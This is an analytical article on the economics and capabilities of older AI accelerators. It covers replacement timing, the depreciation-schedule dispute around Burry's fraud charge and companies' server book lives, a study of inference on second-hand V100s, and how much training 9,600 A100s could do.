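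Rents support his claim, but a year before the interview was October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts hit their lowest price. A comparison with early 2025 would have been much less favorable. Zuckerberg also gave no figure, and he benefits if people believe the claim because he owns a huge fleet. Feeley himself warns that an H100 is valuable in a shortage and far less so in a glut, and that an operator short of power may remove a working chip to make room for a better one.

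Many A100s still run even though the A100 loses the comparison in the table. One reason is that the comparison applies only if the owner can get new chips, and for much of 2026 few could at short notice. Those who did mostly put them in new buildings. CoreWeave alone added nearly 500 megawatts of power in one quarter, so it could plug in new chips without removing old ones. Long contracts also keep old chips running. Dylan Patel estimates that more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing power is on terms of over three years, and an owner can't retire a chip that a customer has already paid to use.

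Money is another obstacle. A megawatt can power about 1,250 A100s or 480 GB300s, and buying the GB300s would take around $25 million at the cost assumed above. After paying that off, the owner would gain about $4 million a year, provided rents held up. Goedecke also argues that providers short of cash can keep running A100s at a profit even when richer competitors have better chips. The sites may be unsuitable too, since Nvidia's 72-chip racks need liquid cooling and many buildings that house A100s have only air cooling.

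### Choosing when to replace

The test above compares an old chip with today's new one. A careful owner also has to consider next year's chip, because anyone who uses a kilowatt of power capacity for B200s now will probably leave them in place for years, and Rubin is already shipping.

*An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency*, a 2025 study of server upgrade cycles, looked at this problem for servers in general. In its case study, varying the time between replacements and accounting for future servers balanced performance, cost and environmental impact better than fixed cycles did. The method still needs good forecasts of future hardware and more realistic assumptions about how servers age. The past two years made it obvious that nobody has good forecasts of accelerator rents.

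Microsoft's *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* proposes planning three stages of an AI data centre together: constructing the building, choosing and refreshing the hardware, and operating it. Choices at one stage limit the others, since a building's power and cooling determine which chips it can take later. The paper reports a total cost 40% lower than with traditional methods, but that saving comes from all the changes combined, including software improvements, not from better-timed replacement alone.

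The chips already on sale show why no fixed number of years works for everyone. Rubin at full power does about 1.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as a B200, so an owner who mostly serves models in that format has a good reason to wait for it. It does about a quarter less 16-bit arithmetic per watt, so waiting brings no efficiency gain for that work. At September's prices, an owner of H100s also loses little by waiting, because the old chips earn about as much per kilowatt as the replacements would.

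### If supply catches up

Almost every reason to keep old chips running in 2026 depended on scarcity. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* forecasts that supply growth will catch up with demand growth around 2028, after which rents for older generations will fall back towards their cash operating cost. The forecast rests on wide-ranging estimates, and its figures for 2027 and 2028 are meant only as a guide to direction. In March, SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising for the time being, but said that a faster build-out of GB300 clusters or slower revenue growth at the AI labs could reverse the rise.

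An A100 rented all the time would have to earn about $0.40 an hour to cover the running costs used here, and an H100 about $0.65. Dylan Patel's figure of $0.70 for an H100 in a world of unlimited Rubin chips is only $0.05 higher, so a little idle time would make the H100 unprofitable to run.

When new chips are plentiful, how long owners keep old ones depends on the electricity supply. If electricity is scarce, Kshirsagar's case applies in full. Owners can get the new chips they want but lack the power to run them alongside the old ones, so they will remove working H100s that still cover their running costs. If electricity is plentiful too, competition will push the rents of new chips down towards what they cost to buy and run. A replacement then earns nothing beyond those costs, and an old chip can stay in use until it no longer covers its own running cost.

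If demand for AI collapsed, rents would fall, but owners would also have less money for replacements, so Goedecke expects them to run their H100s and even A100s for six years or longer. They would still switch off any chip whose rent fell below its running cost, even if they couldn't afford to replace it.

A glut could also bring two generations to the end of their economic lives at nearly the same time. In December 2025 an A100 rented for 64% as much as an H100, which is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths (60%) and about double the ratio of their 16-bit speeds. If the A100 kept renting for 60% as much as the H100, both rents would fall to the chips' running costs at almost the same time, when the H100 rented for around $0.67 an hour. If customers with plenty of choice began to pay for 16-bit speed instead of memory bandwidth, the A100's rent would fall to its running cost first,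 when an H100 still rented for about $1.27 an hour.

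## The dispute over depreciation schedules

A chip's book life affects how much profit its owner reports while the chip is in use, but not when the owner switches it off, because the money is already spent. Since late 2025, investors have argued about whether the largest technology companies chose book lives that are too long. The sums are large. At the end of 2025, Meta held servers and network equipment that had cost $98 billion, up from $68 billion a year earlier, and Amazon's had cost $172 billion, according to company figures on edgar.tools.

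### Three years or six

A company that buys an H100 for $40,000 usually pays straight away, but it spreads the reported expense over the chip's book life. The expense reported each year is called depreciation. Most large owners use the straight-line method, which subtracts the chip's expected resale value at the end of its book life from its cost and divides the rest equally between the years. If that resale value is zero, the expense is $13,333 a year over three years, or $6,667 a year over six.

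The table applies both book lives to the H100 bought in late 2023 whose earnings appear above, using the corrected running costs.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Profit, three-year book life | Profit, six-year book life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29,300 | $16,000 | $22,600 |
| 2 | $14,600 | $1,300 | $7,900 |
| 3 | $11,500 | −$1,800 | $4,800 |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | $8,700 | $8,700 | $2,000 |
| Six-year total | $81,000 | $41,000 | $41,000 |

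Depreciating a $40,000 chip over six years instead of three raises reported profit by $6,667 in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three. Cash flow is the same under both schedules.

The effect on a whole fleet depends on growth. Suppose a company starts from nothing and buys $1 billion of servers every year. With a three-year book life, its depreciation is $333 million in the first year, $667 million in the second and $1 billion from the third year on. With a six-year book life, it reaches $1 billion only in the sixth year. From then on, annual depreciation is the same under both schedules, but the longer one has postponed $1.5 billion of expense, which the company will have to report once it stops buying. A long book life therefore raises reported profit most while a company is expanding, and all the companies in this dispute are expanding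 fast.

Companies can also revise a chip's estimated useful life while they own it. The owner then spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life and leaves past results unchanged (Sean, 2026, *GPU Depreciation Explained*). Small revisions can therefore have a large effect on yearly expense. A three-year-old chip that cost $40,000 and has a five-year book life has $16,000 left to depreciate, or $8,000 a year for two years. Adding half a year lowers that to $6,400 a year, so a 10% longer life cuts the yearly expense by 20%.

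### What the companies chose

These companies include accelerators in the book life they report for servers, or for servers and network equipment together. None reports a separate book life for accelerators.

| Company | Book life of servers, in years | Latest annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4, then 5 from January 2022, 6 from January 2024, and 5 for some equipment from January 2025 | 6, or 5 for some equipment |
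| Microsoft | 4, then 6 from July 2022 | 2 to 6 |
| Alphabet | 4, then 6 from January 2023 | 6 |
| Meta | 4, then 5 by 2024 and 5.5 for most equipment from January 2025 | 5 to 5.5 |
| Oracle | 4, then 5 from June 2022 and 6 from June 2024 | 6 (fiscal 2025) |
| CoreWeave | 5, then 6 from January 2023 | 6 |

Alphabet and Microsoft both used three-year schedules as recently as early 2020 and had doubled them about three years later. Microsoft has since made another change, but only for buildings. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that from July 2026 the company spreads the cost of data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15.

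Amazon is the only company in the table that has shortened its depreciation schedule after lengthening it. The extensions raised its net income by $2.8 billion in 2022 and $2.5 billion in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In January 2025, Amazon cut the depreciation period for "a subset" of its equipment from six years to five, which increased that year's depreciation by $1.4 billion and reduced net income by $1.0 billion. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributes the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

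Amazon doesn't reveal which equipment it meant, but its quarterly figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The extra depreciation grew from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $500 million in the fourth. Shortening the schedule from six years to five adds a thirtieth of a new server's cost to its yearly expense, and about an eighteenth for a server that is already two years old. An extra $500 million a quarter would correspond to between $36 billion and $60 billion of equipment, or roughly a fifth to a third of what Amazon owned. Much of this was probably AI servers, given the reason Amazon gave and how quickly the extra depreciation grew.

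On the same day, Meta instead extended the book life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that this lowered the year's depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion ($1.00 a share). Without the change, depreciation would have been about 16% higher. Unlike Amazon's figure, which includes purchases made during 2025, Meta's covers only equipment in service by the end of 2024, so the full benefit to Meta was somewhat larger.

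Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, considers the opposite conclusions of two experienced operators more informative than most analysts' models. The operators moved their depreciation schedules in opposite directions but ended up only half a year apart, at 5 and 5.5 years, both well above three.

The neoclouds have more at stake because accelerators make up so much of their assets. 天极网's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长？* cites an outside estimate that a five-year book life would have added about $240 million to CoreWeave's depreciation in the second quarter of 2026, raising its operating loss from $49 million to about $290 million. Its competitor IREN already uses five years, and Nebius moved from four to five in January 2026.

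### Burry's charge

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 collapse of the American housing market, accused the big technology companies of "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", by which he meant spreading depreciation over too many years. He argued that Nvidia's short product cycle limits the economic life of its chips to two or three years, yet the companies depreciate them over five or six (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Depreciation of GPUs*). Burry calculated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated that this would inflate reported profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta (Roytburg, 2025, *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*).

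Hardly anyone disputes that the product cycle is short. If anything, Burry's supporters think his estimate of its length is generous. Jim Morrow, founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, told Roytburg that Nvidia now releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, and Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, described the cycle as annual.

The argument goes wrong when it then infers a two-year life from a two-year cycle. The replacement test above shows that an old chip can be worth its electricity for several generations after a new one ships. Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers use book lives of four to six years because that is how long they have found the chips to last in use. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), an abridged version of Usvyatsky's analysis, gives this reply as CNBC reported it. American accounting rules also base useful life on how long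 the particular owner expects to benefit from the equipment, which can be much longer than the time until something better comes out.

Jarc's answer was that H100s were still in demand mainly because a few companies, living on investors' money, were selling computing power to their users below cost. He put the chips' true economic life at one or two years. He could be right about the subsidy, and rents would fall if the investors' money ran out. But subsidised rent is still income for the chips' owners, and H100s bought in 2023 have already earned good money for more than two years.

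Resale prices seem to give Burry only limited support, because they fit a six-year schedule better than a three-year one. The *National Law Review* article cites a report that H100 systems sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule values a three-year-old chip at half its cost, and a three-year schedule values it at zero, so that price suggests that six years is somewhat too long and three is much too short. 聯合新聞網's *晶片難估值／AI基建搶擴張 拿GPU來融資* (2026) gives a normal range of half to two-thirds of the new price for chips two to three years old, which almost exactly matches the six-year schedule. Depreciation spreads a cost over time and isn't meant to track the market price, so a match doesn't prove that a schedule is right, but a large gap would be a reason to question it.

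Usvyatsky points out that when Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their servers' book lives, ordinary processors still filled many of their data centres. The companies were probably estimating how long servers in general last, not GPUs in particular. A better argument than Burry's is that they didn't revisit that estimate as they filled their buildings with GPUs. Usvyatsky expects the companies still using six years to follow Amazon down to five.

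### Where the $176 billion comes from

Burry's $176 billion total depends almost entirely on the useful life he assumes. For the company that buys $1 billion of servers a year, a three-year book life produces $1 billion more depreciation over the first three years than a six-year life does, while a five-year life produces only $200 million more. If five years is closer to the truth, most of Burry's total disappears.

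*The Economist* made a similar calculation in September 2025, which Roytburg summarises. It found that a three-year schedule would lower the annual pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year schedule would double that reduction. Burry's figure averages $59 billion a year. Some of the difference must come from timing, since his estimate covers 2026 to 2028, when the fleets would be much larger.

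Even on Burry's assumptions, the companies would only be postponing the $176 billion of depreciation to later years, when they might find it harder to bear. The delay still matters to anyone who buys shares at a price based on this year's profit.

It is hard to call any of this fraud. Usvyatsky explains that American rules treat book life as an estimate, which a company may revise for the future with its auditor's agreement. A critic who calls an old estimate an error would have to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time. Amazon and Meta also disclosed how each change affected their profits, which suggests they were not trying to hide the changes.

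Bank of America's analysts answered the wider pessimism by pointing to Nvidia's data-centre orders, worth more than $500 billion. Those orders are evidence of demand for new chips, but not of how long the old ones will last.

Nearly everyone quoted in this argument has a financial interest in it. Burry was betting against AI companies. Roytburg notes that Morrow owned no technology shares and would benefit if their prices fell. On the other side, Nvidia sells more chips if buyers expect them to last, and the chips' owners report higher profits now if they assume a longer useful life.

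### The right length, badly spread

Zeoli thinks both camps are arguing about the wrong thing. He accepts the six-year figure, but points out that an accelerator earns much more early in its life than late, which straight-line depreciation does not reflect. In his view, hyperscalers' profit margins currently look better than they should, but for a different reason than the one Burry gives.

American rules allow any systematic and rational method, including ones that put more of the expense in the early years. A standard one is sum-of-the-years'-digits. For a six-year life, the accountant adds 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. For the $40,000 H100, the yearly charges are as follows.

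| Year | Straight-line expense | Sum-of-the-years'-digits expense | Profit with sum-of-the-years'-digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,700 | $11,400 | $17,900 |
| 2 | $6,700 | $9,500 | $5,100 |
| 3 | $6,700 | $7,600 | $3,900 |
| 4 | $6,700 | $5,700 | $3,000 |
| 5 | $6,700 | $3,800 | $4,900 |
| 6 | $6,700 | $1,900 | $6,800 |

This H100 earns 68% of its six-year cash in the first three years. Sum-of-the-years'-digits depreciation closely matches that, charging 71% of the chip's cost in those years. Six-year straight-line depreciation charges 50%, and a schedule using Burry's three-year life charges 100%, so Zeoli's complaint looks well founded for a chip like this one.

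The difference would be large for a growing company. In the first three years of the $1 billion-a-year build-out, switching from straight-line to sum-of-the-years'-digits adds about $520 million of depreciation, even with the same six-year life. That is about half what Burry's three-year life would add. He could therefore be wrong about how long chips last and still be partly right that current profits are too high.

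But how well a depreciation method matches a chip's income depends on how the owner rents out the chip. The example assumes spot prices, which were extremely high in 2023. An owner with a five-year, fixed-price contract earns the same amount every year, so straight-line depreciation suits that chip well. Much of CoreWeave's fleet is on long contracts, so the case for changing its depreciation method is weaker.

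### Rajgopal's study of Meta's fleet

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Shivaram Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor at Columbia University, reconstructed the makeup of Meta's chip fleet from public data to see how much an outsider can learn about one company's chips. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He picked Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and because, he writes, it doesn't rent computing power to others, which makes its accounts easier to read.

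He argues that people on both sides conflate three questions: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital. The fact that old chips still work doesn't answer any of them. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still regret buying it, and replacing chips quickly doesn't show that the old ones had lost their value.

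Rajgopal also distinguishes several ways to value a chip, which people in the debate often switch between without noticing. Our H100, now about three years old, shows how they differ.

| Way to value the chip | Rough value | How it is worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $20,000 | $40,000 less three years of six-year straight-line depreciation |
| Value in use | $22,000 | Three more years at $8,700, discounted at 10% a year |
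| Exit value | $20,000 or less | Resale at half the new price or below |
| Replacement value | $23,000 | A new GB300 at $52,000, with about 2.3 times the speed |

The four values are close, so on these assumptions a six-year book life doesn't overstate the chip's value by much. But that result depends on 2026 rents. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, with customers still paying for 70% of the hours, the chip would clear only about $4,700 a year, or $14,000 over the three years left. Burry made his charge a few weeks after that low, when six years looked much more optimistic than it does now.

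American accounting rules require a company to write equipment down to its market value if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and finally selling the equipment is less than the book value. At $1.70 an hour, our H100 would fail this test if tested alone, unless it could still be sold for about $6,000 at the end. It would pass easily if a customer paid for every hour. Companies usually test equipment in groups, so cash from profitable chips can offset the shortfall from unprofitable ones.

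For Meta, the most relevant of these numbers is value in use, but outsiders can't determine it because the revenue from an accelerator that ranks advertisements also depends on Meta's software, data and engineers. Used-chip prices offer a check independent of management, but the market is thin and, according to Rajgopal, Meta never sells its chips. In a shorter version for *Forbes*, he therefore called for Meta to publish a table of its fleet that investors could audit. Such a table would also be the best available evidence of when large owners retire their accelerators.

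### Eight years, according to Nvidia

In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Yahoo Finance at the company's Berlin conference that chips once thought to last four years may last eight or more. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*, he reasoned that the chips perform well, suit many kinds of work and keep improving through software updates. 天极网 reports that he also expects the new Rubin generation to last seven or eight years.

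Accelerators could plausibly last eight years physically, given the low replacement rates in most of the fleets described earlier. That they will stay economically useful that long is still a forecast, since the oldest A100s are only six years old. Nvidia's software policy also casts some doubt on the claim, because the company dropped the V100 from new versions of CUDA after eight years. On that schedule, the updates Huang relies on would stop at about the age he promises.

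Huang also said, according to 天极网, that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion and brings in about $40 billion a year, so it pays for itself in little more than a year. At the power draw used earlier, a gigawatt supports around 480,000 GB300s. At the $5.60 an hour assumed above, they would bring in $23 billion a year even if all of them were rented around the clock. To reach $40 billion, they would have to rent for about $9.60 an hour, which is closer to what Google is reportedly paying SpaceX. Huang's $40 billion is also revenue, before electricity and other running costs.

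Nvidia's Jensen Huang has a reason to want chips to have long useful lives, since lenders will lend more against a chip they expect to be worth something in year six. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, with the chips as security for the loans. Huang told CNBC that Nvidia wants its computing power to become a "financeable asset", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Wants AI Chips To Be A 'Financeable Asset'*.

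So far, lenders are less confident than Huang. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors value the chips less than Nvidia does. 聯合新聞網 quotes a manager at Impax Asset Management as saying that banks usually base GPU loans on three to four years of depreciation. It also reports that CoreWeave's $8.5 billion GPU-backed loan earned its good credit rating mainly because Meta had contracted to make the payments. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of the resale value in some deals, so it loses money if the chips' value falls too far, but it says the guarantees don't exceed 25%.

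The banks' figure of three to four years doesn't support Burry, because lenders want to be repaid well before the collateral loses its value. They would choose a cautious figure even if they expected the accelerators to last six years.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a more modest case at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. In Rajgopal's paraphrase, he argued that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that a few weeks earlier he told investors that Microsoft's work on everything from data-centre design to models had raised the throughput of its Copilot workloads by more than 50% in a quarter. Nadella didn't say how much of that gain came from old chips. Better software usually helps new chips too, sometimes more than old ones, so it can make an H100 more productive without making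 it more competitive with a B200.

### Book life and resale

Adding six years to purchase dates gives a poor forecast of when today's accelerators will reach the secondary market. A100s bought in 2020 have already reached the end of a six-year book life, yet many still run, and CoreWeave has rented some out into 2029. Once a chip is fully depreciated, keeping it adds no further depreciation expense, so any rent above the running cost adds to the owner's reported profit.

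Companies also don't start depreciating equipment until they put it into service, and by the end of 2025 Meta had $50 billion and Amazon $72 billion of unfinished construction on their books. Morrow complained to Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for electricity loses a billion dollars a month to depreciation. That rate assumes a life of about three years. If the chips aren't yet in service, the company reports no depreciation on them, even though they fall behind newer chips while they wait.

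Longer depreciation schedules may slightly delay the sale of some chips on the secondary market. If a company sells a three-year-old H100 for $15,000 while $20,000 of its cost is still on the books, it has to report a $5,000 loss. A company that had written the chip off in three years would report a $15,000 gain on the same sale. Both companies receive the same cash, but managers who care about this quarter's profit may put off a sale that would show a loss.

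A financial crisis could have the opposite effect. If several neoclouds failed together, their lenders might sell large numbers of accelerators with half their book life left. 聯合新聞網 reports that the market has never had a large forced sale of old GPUs, and that in a crisis lenders might recover only a third of the value they assumed when lending. Buyers would then get fairly modern chips very cheaply, years earlier than any depreciation schedule would suggest.

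Book value also does not measure what a chip can do. A fully depreciated A100 has the same memory and speed as it did when new.

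## What older accelerators can still train and run

An old chip can still do a given task even if it is far too slow or costly to compete with new ones. No cloud company would buy V100s today to compete with B200s, but a model that ran on V100s in 2024 runs on them just as well now. Most buyers care about competitiveness, but a buyer who can't get new chips mainly wants to know whether the old ones are good enough.

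### 128 second-hand V100s

Cao and colleagues built a cluster of used V100s, the DumpsterCluster, which is a good test of old chips on fairly modern models. It has 16 servers with eight V100s each, and every part was second-hand, including the processors, motherboards and network cards. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024. By March 2026 the same parts would have cost $22,000, including only $7,680 for the GPUs, while a new server with eight B200s cost $600,000. The team used the cluster for a year to serve real inference requests.

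Each of these V100s has 16 GB of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model must be split across many of them. A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them in order. Common serving software such as vLLM splits each layer across all the chips in a server. The chips must then exchange partial results at every layer, which requires fast links. Cao and colleagues instead gave each chip whole layers. The first chip finishes its layers, passes the result to the second and starts on another user's token.

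With one layer per chip, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 80 V100s. Only each layer's output travels between chips, at about 3 GB per second, a hundredth of what the V100's NVLink can carry. The servers' CPUs move this data while the GPUs work on the next batch, so the GPUs rarely pause to send it.

The team ran three tests on two Llama 3.1 models. The long-prompt test had 1,259 input tokens and at most 128 output tokens, the long-answer test had 199 input tokens and up to 1,024 output tokens, and the third test replayed 500 real chats. The table gives the results in tokens per second.

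| Model and test | B200 | H100 | A100 (80 GB) | 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 62,700 | 29,300 | 12,500 | 223,900 |
| 8B, long answers | 26,000 | 11,500 | 5,900 | 8,100 |
| 8B, real chats | 43,900 | 9,300 | 4,600 | 21,500 |
| 70B, long prompts | 37,000 | 19,900 | 8,600 | 1,500 |
| 70B, long answers | 24,700 | 10,400 | 5,400 | 2,500 |
| 70B, real chats | 41,900 | 5,300 | 3,400 | 3,500 |

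The tests compare the whole V100 cluster with one newer chip on the 8-billion-parameter model and with eight on the 70-billion-parameter model. When prompts are long, the V100s easily outperform the newer hardware on the small model but fall far behind on the large one. That is the headline result, though the other tests fit it less closely. When answers are long, for example, 128 V100s produce fewer tokens from the small model than a single H100 does.

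The software probably accounts for some of that weakness. The small model runs on groups of four V100s, and each chip needs about 4.4 milliseconds to read its quarter of the parameters. If each read produced one token, a group would generate about 225 tokens a second. The measured rate was 254, so the software seems to have served very few users with each read. Better programming might raise the rate a lot.

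The V100 cluster's result for the large model with long prompts looks wrong. A 70-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times as much arithmetic per token as an 8-billion-parameter one, so the cluster's small-model result implies about 25,600 tokens a second for the large model. The reported figure is 1,500, or 6% of that, whereas the newer chips reached between 65% and 76% of the speeds predicted in the same way. The V100 figure may count only output tokens, while all the others also count prompt tokens. Including the prompt would put the cluster at about 16,400 tokens a second, or 64% of the prediction, which is faster than eight A100s.

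The figures for 128 V100s are also exact multiples of the figures for groups of four or sixteen, so the team apparently multiplied instead of measuring the full cluster. That is reasonable if each group runs its own copy of the model. But Cao and colleagues report that going from four chips to 128 raised the small model's throughput only 7.6-fold. With that scaling, the cluster would be slightly slower than one B200 in its best test.

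### What the tokens cost

The next table gives Cao and colleagues' estimates of hardware and electricity costs over three years, in US cents per million tokens. The first number in each pair is based on a Chinese industrial electricity price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the second on an American price of 12 cents. The H100s and A100s are second-hand.

| Model and test | B200 | H100 | A100 (80 GB) | V100 |
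|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| 8B, long answers | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 5 |
| 8B, real chats | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| 70B, long prompts | 17 / 18 | 8 / 9 | 6 / 7 | 12 / 26 |
| 70B, long answers | 26 / 26 | 16 / 16 | 10 / 11 | 7 / 15 |
| 70B, real chats | 15 / 16 | 31 / 32 | 15 / 18 | 5 / 11 |

Electricity is a small part of the cost for every chip except the V100, whose owner pays little for hardware and a lot for electricity. For the large model with long prompts, used A100s are the cheapest choice. Using them costs half as much as using V100s where electricity is cheap, and about a quarter as much where it is expensive.

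The estimates favor the V100s, which come out cheapest in the other two large-model tests when power is cheap. Their hardware cost covers only the GPUs. Including the whole $22,000 cluster raises the long-answer cost with cheap power from 7 cents to 13, which is more than the A100's 10, although the A100 price also leaves out its servers. The carbon figures also imply that each V100 drew about 60 watts, a fifth of its maximum, while the newer chips drew between 58% and 83% of theirs. If the V100s actually drew 150 watts, their electricity would cost two and a half times as much. In the chat test, the A100s and H100s were at a disadvantage because they ran a much older version of vLLM than the B200s did.

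Used A100s are therefore the safest choice for a model of this size, but both kinds of old chip can run it for less than customers pay. Cao and colleagues give a market price of 88 cents per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 cents for an 8-billion one. The costs above leave out staff and buildings, but the margin is easily large enough to cover both.

Old chips compare much worse on carbon. On China's average electricity, the V100s emitted about 3.7 times as much carbon dioxide per token as a B200 when running the small model with long prompts, and 41 times as much with the large one. The second figure relies on the suspicious throughput result, but the remaining tests give factors between 16 and 43. Manufacturing accounts for very little of the V100s' total emissions, so reusing them saves almost no carbon compared with what their extra electricity use emits. Even on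 wind power, V100s running the large model with long prompts emit 17 to 46 grams per million tokens, compared with 25 grams for B200s on the Chinese grid.

Old chips use less energy than new ones mainly when the load is very light. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared Nvidia's T4, a 70-watt chip from 2018, with the 300-watt RTX 6000 Ada from 2023. When serving one request at a time with a 7-billion-parameter model, the T4 was 2.2 times slower but used 20% less energy. With more requests at once, it used up to 2.9 times as much energy as the newer chip, and it ran out of memory on the largest loads. The T4 could therefore suit a school or small firm that sends one question at a time, but not a busy commercial service.

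### Running today's models

Both Llama models date from July 2024, and even the long-prompt test used fewer than 1,300 input tokens. Nvidia now treats 100,000 tokens as typical. At that length, the 70-billion-parameter model's KV cache takes about 33 GB per user, which is more than the combined memory of two of these V100s.

Adding chips to the assembly-line design lets the cluster serve more users but doesn't give any one user a faster answer, because the chips still read their shares of the parameters one after another for each token. Reading 140 GB at the V100's 0.9 TB per second takes 156 milliseconds, so each user gets at most six tokens a second. That is fast enough for a chat, but generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer would take at least 26 minutes.

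Many newer models are easier to run on old chips than their size suggests, because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.3 TB, which fits in the DumpsterCluster's 2 TB of memory. Each token would take at least 82 milliseconds, about half as long as with the much smaller Llama. The cluster has never run this model and would need software changes to do so, but its memory and bandwidth don't rule it out.

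The largest commercial models are harder to run on older chips. Developers keep the sizes of these models secret, but in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 3.6 trillion parameters and use about 450 billion of them per token. Storing all the parameters at 8 bits would take 225 of these V100s, 45 of the larger A100s or 13 Rubin chips, with no room left for users' text. If each V100 held whole layers, every token would take at least half a second. A100s have links fast enough for the usual method of splitting each layer across eight chips, which could reduce the time to around 28 milliseconds.

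The A100 is therefore much better suited to this work than the V100. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reported in August 2025 that Chinese companies were rebuilding used A100s and H100s into inference systems, and attributed the A100's appeal to its large memory and mature software. The article also rated a reused A100 above a new H20, which is doubtful for generating long answers because the H20 has about twice the A100's memory bandwidth, though only half its 16-bit computing speed.

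### Training on 9,600 A100s

Training is harder for old chips, because thousands of them have to work as one machine. Take 9,600 A100s, the number in one second-hand sale offer, and suppose they run for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed:

9,600 × (312 × 10¹² operations per second) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

This is almost exactly the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but doesn't forbid such training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

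| Training run | Operations | Time on 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (2024) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 2.6 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 13 years |
| Largest models of 2026 (guesses) | 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 8 to 26 years |

Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* also puts the Llama model just under 10²⁵ FLOP. The GPT-4 row comes from leaked data, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* summarises as 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. GPT-4 was the best model in the world when it came out, so A100s can train a very good model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest training run of known size.

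Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many took "considerably less" and reports that the count includes every stage of training.

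"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks they include the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first version of Fable 5, while *my picture of the present in ai* suggests about 10²⁷ for Mythos. Even so, the disclosure puts some of this year's leading models much closer to what old hardware could train. About 93,000 A100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

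About 170 Rubin chips training in 8-bit precision could match the 9,600 A100s, and they would fit in three racks. Any developer who had the choice would use the Rubin chips, but the A100s would still complete the training run.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The 9,600 A100s have more than enough memory to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the model needs about 1.1 TB, or at least 14 of the 80 GB A100s. The chips could be split into 600 groups of 16, with each group holding a copy of the model and training on a different share of the text.

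The groups must then pool their corrections after every step, which a badly assembled cluster would do too slowly. Suppose each step covers 16 million tokens. The arithmetic takes about 5.6 seconds, and each chip has to send about 17.5 GB of corrections. A typical A100 server has a 200-gigabit network card for every chip, which can send that in 0.7 seconds. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection it would take 14 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Someone who buys 9,600 A100s in their original servers, with the switches and cables, can therefore use them for training, but a buyer of loose boards would first need to get servers and a fast network.

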